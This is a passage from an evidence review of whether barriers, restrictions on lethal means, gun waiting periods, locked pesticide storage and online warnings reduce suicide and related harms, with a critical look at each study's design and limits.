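|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| All suicides by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| Suicides by other methods | 1.04 | 0.90–1.22 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

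The ratio of 0.77 includes the protected site, and Too and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to the deaths prevented there. The best estimate for other sites of the same type is no change. This is consistent with NICE's figure, because NICE's interval includes no change.

Too and colleagues also explain the 44 percent rise at nearby sites mentioned earlier, which their own group had reported. That result depended heavily on one Canadian study, and a longer follow-up to that study no longer found an increase. The new estimates may still exaggerate displacement, because most of the data could not be adjusted for population growth, which would tend to raise the number of deaths everywhere. The possible rise at sites of a different type, with an interval from a 10 percent fall to a 58 percent increase, still deserves attention.

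The estimate in the last row of the table ranges from a 17 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, which is too imprecise to show whether barriers save lives overall. In Australia, well-known sites account for about 1 percent of suicides, so preventing every death at them would lower the national total by only about 1 percent. The effect is easier to detect when one site accounts for a large share of the deaths. Dwyer (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, examined a bridge that accounted for nearly 40 percent of suicides by that method in an Australian state. The next most common site accounted for 1.6 percent. After the bridge got a barrier, the rate by that method fell across the whole state.

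Too and colleagues suggest that people may not go to another site because they don't know of one or because a particular place means something to them. An explanation based on effort would instead be that other sites are farther away or harder to find. In an earlier Australian study, more than 70 percent of those who died at well-known sites lived over five kilometres away, so they were not choosing the most convenient option. For some people, the barrier may have worked by closing the one place they had in mind. If so, its effect is weak evidence of how a small increase in effort would affect someone who doesn't care about the place.

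### A barrier that was taken down and put back

Nearly all this evidence concerns adding barriers, but in 1996 a city in New Zealand removed the safety barriers that had stood on a bridge for 60 years. It installed new ones in 2003. Beautrais, Gibb and colleagues (2009) compared the three periods in *Removing bridge barriers stimulates suicides*. There were five suicides at the bridge in the last five years of the old barriers, 19 in the six years without barriers, and none in the first four years of the new ones.

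Beautrais and colleagues describe a fivefold increase after the removal, but the yearly rates in NICE's summary rose only about threefold, from 1.0 to 3.2. The larger figure fits a shorter comparison, with three deaths in the four years before the removal and 15 in the four years after. The increase was large by either measure, and its later reversal makes coincidence less likely. Some other event in 1997 might explain the rise, but it would take a second event to explain why the deaths stopped in 2003.

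The reversal was not exact, because the new barriers covered the whole bridge and so were a stronger obstacle than the old ones, which had not. The city also put up the new barriers in response to the deaths. If part of the increase was a chance cluster, deaths would have fallen somewhat anyway.

A more important limitation is that suicides by the same method did not increase across the whole region. Researchers had regional data for the two years before and the two years after the removal, and there were 14 such deaths in each period. Deaths at the bridge rose from two to seven, while deaths elsewhere fell from 12 to seven. These figures suggest that removing the barrier shifted deaths from other sites to the bridge without changing the total.

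That would be displacement in reverse, with people drawn to a place that had become easier to use. But totals of 14 and 14 are too small to show whether this happened. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from a halving of the region's rate to a doubling. The case is good evidence that removing a barrier can quickly increase harm at the place it protected, but it cannot show whether harm increased in the population. Because it involves a single bridge, and a barrier whose removal changed a familiar place, the threefold rise should not be used to predict other kinds of harm.

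### Gas and pesticides

The largest national falls in suicide followed changes that mainly made methods less lethal rather than adding effort. Household gas became less deadly, and pesticide bans removed particular products from sale while many less dangerous ones remained. Buckley and Gunnell attribute the most dramatic reductions to lower lethality rather than fewer attempts. They cite Sri Lanka, where the overall suicide rate halved over ten years as the government banned a small number of pesticides.

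These cases are still useful for judging whether people switch to other methods, because the restricted methods were widely used. The 2021 review of poison restrictions, which Steeg and colleagues summarise, covers changes in household gas in 13 countries. Suicides by gas fell in all of them, with rate ratios from 0.03 to 0.82. Suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, with ratios from 1.24 to 1.66, fell in two, and did not change in three. Steeg and colleagues report that the review found no overall evidence of a rise in other methods after restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. That conclusion is too reassuring for gas, because other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries, although some of those rises may have had other causes.

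Whether a rise in suicides by other methods cancels the benefit of restricting one method depends on how common the restricted method was. In the figures for England and Wales given earlier, suicides by other methods rose by 43 percent, but the total still fell by 28 percent because gas had accounted for half of all suicides. If gas had accounted for only a quarter, the same percentage increase would have left the total about 7 percent higher.

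Cleaner car exhaust produced less consistent results. Of eight countries with usable figures, five saw fewer suicides by exhaust gas and two saw more. Suicides by other methods fell in three countries and rose in two. Because new cars replaced old ones gradually, the effect of cleaner exhaust is harder to separate from other influences on suicide rates.

The best evidence that restricting one method can reduce suicide overall comes from pesticide bans. The 2021 review found that pesticide suicides fell in 19 of 23 studies, with ratios between 0.37 and 0.69 where they could be estimated. In the better studies in a 2025 review of more recent work, pesticide suicides fell by 28 to 61 percent and suicides by all methods fell by 7 to 45 percent. Some of those studies accounted for trends that had begun before the bans. Substitution occurred in some places. Suicides by another method increased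 in India, and there were some longer-term increases in Taiwan.

Weaker restrictions seem to be less effective. Some governments have left a pesticide on the market but required buyers to hold a licence, or limited who may sell it. These rules make the product harder to get but keep it available, so they are closer to an effort barrier than a ban is. The 2021 review concluded that bans were more effective than licensing. Another review looked at five studies of measures that reduced access without a ban. Only one study was large enough to give a reliable answer, and it found no reduction in pesticide poisoning. Locked storage, which researchers have tested in a randomised trial, is another such measure.

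This contrast between bans and licensing counts somewhat against the claim that small frictions have large effects. If bans worked mainly by adding effort, we might expect a licence requirement to achieve a fair part of the same benefit. The comparison isn't decisive, because officials may not enforce a licensing rule, and the rule doesn't affect pesticides already in the house. In a farming household, a licensed buyer's relatives may face no extra effort. A ban also makes death less likely among people who still use a pesticide, because the products they can still obtain are less lethal.

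### How much before-and-after comparisons can establish

In December 2025, Steeg and colleagues assessed the research as a whole through 20 reviews, which covered 179 separate studies from 32 countries. They rated 12 of the reviews "critically low" in quality because each had two or more serious weaknesses. The usual ones were not registering a plan in advance and not explaining why each study was excluded, though several reviews dated from before registration was normal. Steeg and colleagues did not reassess the quality of the underlying studies.

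The ratings therefore don't mean that most of the reported effects are false. The Cochrane review of barriers and the 2025 review of pesticides both received the highest rating, and the 2021 review of poisons was rated nearly as high. The evidence on paracetamol is less secure because most of it comes from a review that received the lowest rating. Five of that review's six studies of hospital admissions found decreases of 11 to 31 percent. But many of its studies followed events for only a year or two, which may be why they missed the later return to normal that Hawton and colleagues found.

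The 20 reviews also rest on less independent evidence than their number suggests. Ten of them dealt with barriers, but they drew on only 22 studies between them, often of the same few bridges. Apart from the work on pesticides, almost all the research comes from rich countries.

The evidence for barriers is convincing because the result has been repeated. A drop in deaths after one barrier went up could be a coincidence, but cities in different countries have put up barriers in different years, and deaths at the protected sites have nearly always fallen. The paracetamol law was a single change that took effect across the UK on one date. That left no unaffected part of the country for comparison, so researchers had to rely on other drugs, whose death rates were changing for unrelated reasons.

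Repetition does not remove every bias, because cities tend to build barriers where there have recently been many deaths. If a site that averages two deaths a year happens to have five, and the council puts up a fence, the next year would probably look better even if the fence did nothing. A long record from before the barrier helps with this problem. At some sites deaths almost stopped, and that drop is too large and lasting for this bias to explain.

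Substitution is hardest to rule out when a method is uncommon. Hawton and colleagues estimated that the pack limit prevented 17 deaths a quarter, or 68 a year, but said they could not measure how many people had switched to another method. During much of that period, England and Wales had about 3,650 suicides a year that did not involve drugs, according to figures collected by Morgan and colleagues. If all 68 people had instead died by one of those other methods, that number would have risen by less than 2 percent, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. The lack of a visible increase is therefore weak evidence that these people survived. It is much stronger evidence when the restricted method is as common as gas once was.

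A before-and-after comparison also tracks a whole population, so it can show that fewer people died once a method became harder to reach, but not whether a particular person gave up because of the added effort, waited until the crisis had passed, or made an attempt and survived. For paracetamol, hospital records provide some of this information, and they suggest that deaths fell more because people survived their attempts than because they were deterred from making them. For most barriers, there are no comparable records of attempts.

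## Firearm laws and cohorts: delay, permits and guns at home

A waiting period is a mandatory delay between buying a gun and taking it home. It doesn't bar any buyer or weapon, so it comes close to a pure test of delay. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six US states and the District of Columbia made all gun buyers wait in January 2024. Four more states required a wait for certain types of gun, such as handguns, and licensing laws in some other states had the same effect. The waits ran from 3 to 14 days.

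### Waiting periods

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, suggested three ways a wait could prevent violence. The buyer's anger or despair may pass before the gun arrives, the opportunity to attack someone may close, or a person with a short-lived motive may not bother to buy at all. They collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. Forty-four states (counting the District of Columbia) had a waiting period at some time, but they adopted and dropped them in different years. The researchers could therefore compare the change in a state's death rate when its law changed with the change over the same years in states whose laws stayed the same. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the model is:

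log of death rate = state effect + year effect + β × (waiting period in force) + γ × + other controls

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes from year to year. The coefficient β then measures the remaining difference associated with having a waiting period.

By this method, waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent, or 36 a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent, or 22 to 35 a year. Homicides without guns did not rise, so there was no sign that would-be killers had switched to other weapons.

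The federal Brady Act provided a second test. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required a background check and a five-day wait for handguns bought from dealers, unless a state already had its own system. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because of this law, so their legislators had not chosen the timing. The estimated reductions were again 17 percent for gun homicides and 6 percent for gun suicides. Some states had the background check without the wait because they could run the check instantly, which helps separate the effect of the wait from that of the check.

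The homicide result has weaknesses. In the simplest version of the Brady analysis, which leaves out background checks, the reduction was about 10 percent and could have been due to chance. Luca and colleagues also classified 16 states differently from an earlier study of the act, and they say this recoding made the homicide effect clear. In the longer series, gun homicides were already about 7 percent lower in the year before a waiting period began. That estimate is too imprecise to establish an earlier decline, but if there was one, it should not be attributed to the law.

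The suicide result is more fragile. When the researchers let each state follow its own long-term trend, the estimated effect on gun suicides almost vanished:

| Change linked to a waiting period, 1977–2014 | Main model | With a separate trend for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17% | −12% |
| Gun suicides | −7% | −1% |
| Suicides without guns | −1% | +5% |
| All suicides | −2% | +2% |

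Only the homicide figure in the last column is distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level. The second model isn't necessarily better, since a state's trend line can absorb part of a real effect that builds up slowly. But whether waiting periods appear to reduce suicide depends on which column a reader uses.

A newer study by Arnold and Priestley (2025) supports a modest effect. It found that waiting periods cut gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from the social science data archive ICPSR. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. This is what one would expect if effort matters, because buyers near the border can avoid the wait with a short drive. A state's law may therefore do little for them.

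Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence is that waiting periods reduce gun homicides. *Trends and Disparities* calls it limited. Rosanna Smart, an economist who co-directs gun policy reviews at the research organisation RAND, told Governing that there was moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce both homicides and suicides.

### Permits to purchase

A permit-to-purchase law requires people to get a licence before buying a gun. Applying takes time and paperwork, but the authorities also refuse some applicants, so any effect of the law may come from screening rather than effort.

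The best-known estimate comes from Connecticut, which introduced its law in 1995. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study that constructed a comparison from states without such laws. The study estimated that gun homicides were 40 percent lower with the law than they would have been without it. A difference-in-differences analysis found a smaller reduction.

States that pass permit laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* warns that causation could run backwards if states with low or falling gun homicide are more likely to pass such laws. In an additional analysis by Luca and colleagues, using a model without economic and demographic controls, handgun permits were associated with 18 percent fewer gun suicides but also with roughly 15 percent fewer suicides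 that did not involve guns. A gun permit has no obvious way of preventing suicides without guns, so something else about those states was probably lowering suicide. With the controls added, the figures shrank to about 10 and 6 percent, and the second was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither model showed fewer gun homicides in states with permits, though Luca and colleagues did not design the analysis to measure the effect of permits.

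Liu, Siegel and Sen (2022), in *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, found that states had fewer gun deaths when nearby states required a permit for every gun purchase. If permit laws displaced gun buying across state lines, neighbouring states might have more gun deaths instead. One explanation for the finding is that fewer guns cross the border, but neighbouring states also resemble each other, and the study largely compared states with each other. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* explains that such comparisons mislead because states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns.

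### Leaving the gun at the base

Israeli conscripts used to take their army weapons home on weekend leave, even if they were cooks or drivers. In 2006 the army ordered them to leave the weapons locked up at the base, so they were without their guns for only a few days at a time.

Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy*, found that the army's suicide rate then fell by 40 percent. Most of the decrease was in gun suicides at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. Before the change, guns had accounted for about 90 percent of suicides in the army, according to a summary by Means Matter, a Harvard prevention campaign, in its *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*.

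Most of the fall in suicides occurred during weekend leave, the only time the weapons rule applied. This timing is the study's most informative result because the army had started a wider prevention programme at the same time, which trained soldiers to notice distress in their friends and placed mental health officers in their units. That programme should have reduced suicides on every day of the week. The timing also suggests that soldiers did not merely postpone suicide until they got their guns back, since weekday deaths should then have risen.

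The number of deaths is small, however. Shelef, Tatsa-Laur and colleagues (2016), in *An effective suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Forces*, counted 344 suicides among conscripts in the 14 years before the programme, or about 25 a year. A 40 percent fall would mean about ten fewer deaths a year, and Lubin and colleagues' figure covers only 2007 and 2008. With so few deaths, a modest rise or fall on weekdays could easily go unnoticed. The programme also began after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely even without it.

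The longer record makes it less plausible that the fall was a chance result of the two years first compared. Shelef and colleagues counted 89 suicides from 2006 to 2012, or about 13 a year, and the rate among men fell by 56 percent. Guns still accounted for 84 percent of suicides from 2007 to 2012. Applying the gun shares to the yearly averages gives a fall in gun suicides from about 22 a year to 11, while suicides by other methods stayed at around two. These figures show no sign of a large switch to other methods, though two deaths a year are too few to rule out a small one.

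This later study can't separate the effect of the weapons rule from that of the rest of the programme, and it had no parallel group of soldiers outside the programme. Shelef and colleagues thought reduced access to weapons might explain the whole effect. Eyal Fruchter, a psychiatrist who helped design the programme, told Think Global Health that the rule alone cut suicides by about 30 percent. His estimate isn't independent, but it fits the weekend pattern. Suicides have since risen again. Official figures in The Media Line's *After the Battlefield* show 17 suspected cases in 2023 and 24 in 2024, while the country was at war.

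### Halving the Swiss army

Swiss soldiers keep their service weapons at home between training courses. Between March 2003 and February 2004, a reform cut the army from about 400,000 soldiers to 200,000, mainly by discharging men at 33 instead of 43. It also raised the fee for keeping the weapon after service and required a licence. Discharged soldiers could still legally buy other guns, but many no longer had one at home by default.

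Reisch, Steffen and colleagues (2013), in *Change in Suicide Rates in Switzerland Before and After Firearm Restriction*, used an interrupted time series to study suicide among men aged 18 to 43. Before the reform, about 137 of these men died by gun suicide each year. Afterwards, gun suicides were 37 a year lower than projected from the earlier trend, while suicides by other methods were about 7 a year higher, so there were roughly 30 fewer suicides a year than projected.

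Reisch and colleagues report that an increase in suicides by other methods offset 22 percent of the reduction in gun suicides. Their figures give 18 percent (6.7 out of 36.7), and 22 percent seems to be the increase divided by the net reduction of 30. The uncertainty matters more than this difference, because the confidence interval for the change in suicides by other methods runs from a small fall to an increase large enough to offset almost half of the reduction in gun suicides.

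The timing fits the reform well. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with 33 false dates, up to 15 years before the reform, and none fitted as well as the real one. Women of the same age showed no significant change. Men aged 44 to 53 are a less reassuring comparison, because their suicides by methods other than guns rose well above projection. Either something else was changing in Switzerland or the straight-line projections were not very reliable. The published intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the projected trend, so they are too narrow.

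This is also a less direct test of effort than the Israeli rule. Leaving the army may itself have relieved stress, and nobody counted the guns in Swiss homes before and after. In October 2007 the government decided to stop giving soldiers ammunition to keep, which may have affected the last year of data.

### New handgun owners in California

*Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed individuals, whereas the studies above all compare groups. The researchers took the voter registrations of 26.3 million adults with no earlier handgun on record and linked them to state records of gun transfers and deaths from October 2004 to the end of 2016. In that period, 676,425 of these adults acquired their first handgun. The researchers compared owners with non-owners in the same neighbourhood, adjusting for age, sex, race and ownership of rifles or shotguns.

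They report hazard ratios, which divide the death rate of owners by that of comparable non-owners. For suicide by any method, the ratio was 3.3 among men and 7.2 among women. For gun suicide it was 7.8 and 35. California has a ten-day waiting period, and the risk changed sharply when it ended:

| Time since first purchase | Gun suicides by owners | Deaths per 100,000 person-years | Hazard ratio |
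|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 days (waiting period) | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 11–30 days | 172 | 471 | 100 |
| 31–90 days | 154 | 147 | 17 |
| 91–365 days | 251 | 61 | 12 |
| 1–3 years | 309 | 46 | 5.4 |
| 4–6 years | 194 | 19 | 1.6 |
| 7–12 years | 119 | 14 | 2.6 |

Nine people died on the first day they could collect the gun, and 102 in the week after that. Some buyers evidently kept their intention through the ten-day wait. The table can't show how many others changed their minds, because those people survived and aren't among the deaths.

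The earlier estimates allow a rough calculation, though. The cohort had 6,691 gun suicides, 172 of them soon after the person collected the gun. If the wait had reduced the total by 5 percent, as in Arnold and Priestley's study, it would have prevented about 350 deaths. That means it would have saved two of every three people who would otherwise have bought a first handgun and died within weeks. Under the earlier delay model, half of such intentions would have to fade in about six days. That is possible, but an effect as large as 11 percent seems unlikely. The calculation ignores people who already owned a gun and bought another, and California may not be typical.

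Selection is also most likely to mislead in the spike after collection. Some people bought a gun because they already intended to die, so their suicide risk led to the purchase. Studdert and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the spike, but they consider it a much less plausible explanation for the 52 percent of owners' gun suicides that came more than a year after the first purchase.

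The researchers checked for other hidden differences between owners and non-owners. Owners did not have a higher rate of suicide by other methods, which suggests that they were not simply more suicidal. But suicidal people with a gun at home may use it instead of another method, which weakens this check. Owners also had no higher death rates from lung cancer or alcoholic liver disease, so heavy smoking or drinking is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could not adjust for mental illness, but national surveys have found similar rates of depression among people with and without guns.

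Finally, they calculated that a hidden trait would have to be about six times as common among owners as among non-owners, and raise the risk of suicide sixfold, to explain the overall result. That result averages the whole study period, including the spike. In years four to six, the ratio for gun suicide was 1.6, and by the same formula a trait about 2.5 times as common among owners could explain it if it also raised the risk about 2.5 times. Selection could therefore explain much of the excess in the first month and perhaps some of it in the later years, but it would have to be very strong to explain the excess in the months in between.

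Even if the ratio were entirely causal, it would not measure the effect of effort alone. A gun at home saves a person in crisis the trouble of obtaining one, but it also makes an attempt much more likely to be fatal.

### Guns assembled at home

In the late 2010s, US companies sold kits of gun parts that buyers could finish and assemble at home, usually with no serial number and no background check. A kit took some manual work, but it spared buyers the wait and paperwork of going through a dealer and required much less skill than building a gun from nothing. A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 classed a kit as a firearm if a buyer could "readily" turn it into a working gun, so sellers had to add serial numbers and run background checks.

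US police forces submitted about 1,600 suspected home-assembled guns to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The count reached about 25,800 in 2022 and 27,500 in 2023, the first full year under the rule. Growth slowed from about a third in 2022 to 7 percent in 2023.

These are counts of guns that police recovered and reported. A recovered gun may never have been fired, or may have been used in several shootings. Officers also became better at recognising such guns, so part of the early increase probably reflects reporting. A gun recovered in 2023 may have come from a kit sold years earlier, which would hide any quick effect of the rule on sales.

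Substitution is an even larger problem. If someone who assembled a gun would otherwise have bought or stolen one, the count goes up by one but the number of armed people stays the same. A twelvefold rise in four years is too large to be only a change in reporting, and it suggests that many people took the easier route once companies offered it. Finding out whether more people were shot as a result would require comparing figures for all shootings between places where kits were easy to get and places where they were hard to get.

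### Why the statewide effects are small

Shank, Smolenski and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means*, accepted only studies that followed an intervention over time alongside a comparison group, a stricter standard than most earlier reviews used. They screened 8,522 studies and included 36, most of them on gun laws and suicide deaths. Stricter laws were associated with a small reduction in suicides, "if any". The data described whole populations, not individuals, and the reviewers found no high-quality randomised trials that met their criteria. They found limited and mixed evidence on methods other than guns, a more cautious conclusion than that of the umbrella review by Steeg and colleagues.

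The latest edition of RAND's review (2026) draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and expresses more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. But RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* describes the evidence for most individual gun policies as weak or inconsistent.

A law can strongly affect the people it reaches and still have a small statewide effect. Of the 6,691 gun suicides in the California cohort, 5,491 were by people with no recorded handgun of their own, who may have used a relative's gun, a rifle or an unrecorded weapon. Most of the rest came more than a year after the first purchase. A waiting period does not slow someone who already has a gun within reach, so it could not have reduced the state's total by much even if it had stopped every impulsive buyer. The Israeli rule, by contrast, applied to weapons soldiers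 already had, in an army where nine out of ten suicides involved a gun.

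## Randomised trials of added friction, and interviews about timing

The Israeli army made it harder for soldiers to reach weapons they already had. Locking up farm pesticides applies the same idea to a common method of self-harm in rural Asia. This approach was tested much more strictly, because researchers in Sri Lanka randomly chose which villages got lockable boxes. Anything else that changed in those years should have affected villages with and without boxes alike.

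### Locked boxes in Sri Lanka

Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, enrolled 180 villages with 53,382 households and about 224,000 people. In half the villages, they offered a lockable plastic box, designed to sit in the ground, to every household that farmed or kept pesticide. They handed out 20,457 of these boxes, which they had piloted for four years. The other villages carried on as usual. For three years, staff who did not know which villages had boxes collected cases of self-harm from hospitals, police and coroners.

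| Events among people aged 14 or over | Villages with boxes | Villages without | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide self-poisoning | 611 | 641 | 0.93 (0.80–1.08) |
| Self-poisoning with any substance | 1,155 | 1,173 | 0.97 (0.86–1.08) |
| Deaths from pesticide self-poisoning | 47 | 38 | 1.22 (0.79–1.87) |
| Deaths from self-harm by any method | 82 | 67 | 1.22 (0.88–1.68) |

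The locked storage boxes had no clear effect on pesticide self-poisoning. Pearson and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall of a third, and more cases occurred than they expected, so they would very probably have detected a large benefit if there had been one. The confidence interval still includes a fall of up to 20 percent. There were too few deaths to show whether the boxes affected mortality. The World Health Organization, the pesticide industry and the International Association for Suicide Prevention had all promoted locked storage before this trial, when the evidence came from small pilots that mainly showed farmers liked it.

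At the end of the trial, 53 percent of surveyed households in the box villages said they locked pesticide away at least sometimes, compared with 5 percent in the other villages. Many households had no pesticide to lock up at the time. Among those that did, the shares were 87 and 10 percent. Some of these households may often have left their boxes open, which could help explain the trial's result. But the boxes did no better in the first year than in the third, as they probably would have if they were a good barrier that people gradually stopped using.

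People could also get pesticide elsewhere. Mohamed, Manuweera and colleagues (2009), in *Pattern of pesticide storage before pesticide self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka*, interviewed 669 hospital patients in the same province some years before the trial. Seventy-six percent used pesticide from inside or just outside the house, 10 percent took it from a field, and 14 percent had bought it within the previous few hours. Even a perfect lock at home would have left about a quarter of these cases unaffected.

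That leaves much of the result unexplained. By these figures, cases in the box villages would have been about 60 percent lower if the locks had stopped everyone who would otherwise have used pesticide from home. The largest fall compatible with the trial, 20 percent, would mean that the locks stopped about a third of those people. The calculation is rough because it treats "at least sometimes" as "always" and assumes that one hospital's patients were typical.

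A more basic problem is that a lock does little to stop someone who has the key. About a third of the patients in the hospital study had bought the pesticide themselves for ordinary use, so they would probably have kept the key. Others may have known where a relative kept it. For many people in crisis, the box may have added only a minute or so of trouble. The trial is good evidence that a barrier this weak does not prevent many attempts, even where attempts are often impulsive, but it is much weaker evidence about barriers that the person cannot open.

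In the hospital study, only eight of the 511 patients who had used pesticide from in or around the home had taken it from locked storage. That could be because locks work or because hardly anyone locked pesticide away, so the figure is easy to misread. Mohamed and colleagues thought locked storage might reduce deaths but doubted it would be enough by itself.

A shared village store is a stronger barrier, because farmers have to walk to it and a manager checks the pesticide in and out. *Implementation of an integrated community-based suicide prevention programme, Gujarat, India* (Vijayakumar, Pathare and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a programme that included such stores. The researchers assigned 62 villages to the programme and 62 to comparison, but eight of the programme villages then refused to take part. Farmers used nearly 90 percent of the stores' lockers at least once. The rate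 ratio was 0.89 (interval 0.62 to 1.27) for suicide attempts and deaths combined, and 0.57 (0.32 to 1.02) for deaths alone.

The second figure is low because suicides in the comparison villages rose from 38 in the year before the programme to 66 in the follow-up year, while the programme villages had 44 in both years. The programme may have prevented a similar rise, or the comparison villages may have had an unusually bad year. The programme also included mental health lessons in schools and training for health workers. Sethi and Eddleston (2021), in *Problems with studying community-level pesticide storage to prevent suicide*, warned before the results came out that this design could not isolate the effect of any one part.

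### Warnings and prompts online

Websites can add friction at random for thousands of people at little cost. For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) set up a men's fitness website with a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. When a visitor clicked on the advertisement, software decided at random whether to show a warning first. Of the visitors who saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter the advertised site, compared with 50 percent of those who saw a warning about police monitoring or the law.

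The same website later advertised free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, randomised the 528 people who clicked. Sixty percent of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 percent of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38 percent of those who also saw an animation of a man's arrest. Relative to no warning, the share who tried to enter fell by 28 percent with the text alone and 37 percent with the animation added, though the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

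These are large effects for a screen that a visitor could dismiss with a click. But they are poor evidence about effort, because a click is hardly any work and the warnings told people that they might be committing a crime. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) compared threatening warnings with messages that offered help. Between 35 and 47 percent of the groups that saw a message went on to the site, against about three-quarters of those who saw none. So a threat may not be necessary, although an offer of help also shows a visitor that somebody has noticed what he is looking for. To measure effort alone, researchers could show some visitors a blank screen that takes one click to dismiss, but the image-sharing trial compared its warnings only with no screen.

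CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime prevention research, rates such warnings "effective". But these trials measured clicks on one fake site, and the researchers could not follow the people who turned back, some of whom may have looked elsewhere. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, helped run a trial of a warning message and chatbot on a real site, Pornhub, from March 2022 to August 2023. It reports that in 82 percent of the sessions that triggered a warning, one message was enough to stop searches for illegal images. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of those people would have stopped after one search anyway.

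The largest online trial involved a milder act and no threat. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial with 219,052 Twitter users. When a user in the treatment group was about to post a reply that Twitter's software rated as offensive, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it. Users sent 69 percent of these replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. Many revisions were cosmetic, such as putting asterisks in a swear word, and only 37 percent of a sample of revised replies had become less offensive.

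Overall, the treatment group sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies, or 5.80 per person instead of 6.20. The total number of replies did not fall measurably, so the reduction wasn't just a result of people leaving the platform. The effect is small partly because users saw the prompt at most twice a day, and it covered only about a third of their offensive replies. By a rough calculation, cancelled and cleaned-up posts account for about three-quarters of the reduction. Most of the rest came from people drafting fewer offensive replies after seeing the prompt. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the study used the company's software to classify replies as offensive.

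Users cancelled 11 percent of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one, even though dismissing the screen took the same effort each time. If the effort of the extra click had been the deterrent, its effect should have lasted better. The prompt probably worked mainly by making people stop and think, and became less effective as they got used to it. Frequent offenders were about as likely as occasional ones to cancel or revise at the first prompt. In this case, then, friction did not affect only people with a passing interest, although even a frequent offender may care little about any particular insult.

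### How long people say they took

Much of the evidence that suicidal crises are often short comes from interviews with survivors. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of an attempt. Of these patients, 48 percent said they had made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode, and 74 percent said they had made it within ten minutes of deciding to act.

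Other studies give different figures because they measured different intervals. In *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, Simon and colleagues (2001) found that 24 percent of 153 young Americans who had survived nearly fatal attempts reported less than five minutes between deciding and acting. In *The characteristics of the suicide attempter*, Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) examined 2,274 emergency patients in Japan. Sixty percent had started thinking of suicide on the day of the attempt, 22 percent in the week before and 19 percent earlier.

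Such figures measure how quickly people acted when nothing stopped them, though they are often cited as the length of a suicidal crisis. Someone who acts within ten minutes might have felt differently an hour later, or might have felt the same for a month. The interviews therefore provide no direct measure of how fast the intention fades in the earlier model. They suggest that a barrier has to be in place before the crisis begins, because family and doctors may have only minutes to step in.

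More direct evidence comes from people who were stopped when they were about to make an attempt. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) traced 515 people who were stopped at a bridge in California between 1937 and 1971. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the belief that a suicidal person will inevitably find another way. It is weaker evidence that delay alone helps, because being stopped by another person brings attention and sometimes treatment, which a fence or a waiting period does not. The people who were stopped may also have been more hesitant than those who died. About 6 percent later died by suicide or other violent causes, which is still a lot, so the danger had not passed for some of them.

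The interviews rely on memory, and Deisenhammer and colleagues point out that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did, even a few days later. Two-thirds of their patients had attempted suicide before, so for most of them the "first thought" was not the first in their lives. A person who has considered suicide for years can truthfully report that the latest episode lasted ten minutes.

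It is also unclear what counts as deciding. Bagge, Littlefield and Lee compared several definitions of an impulsive attempt among 212 patients and found that the share who qualified varied. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 176 people with suicidal thoughts said they had never made a plan, yet 65 percent of them had thought of a method and 29 percent of those asked had made some preparation. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* reports that 12 of 15 survivors described a sudden decision, but that their doubts had often been building beforehand. A sudden decision can therefore follow a long struggle, in which case a brief delay might interrupt the attempt without ending the crisis.

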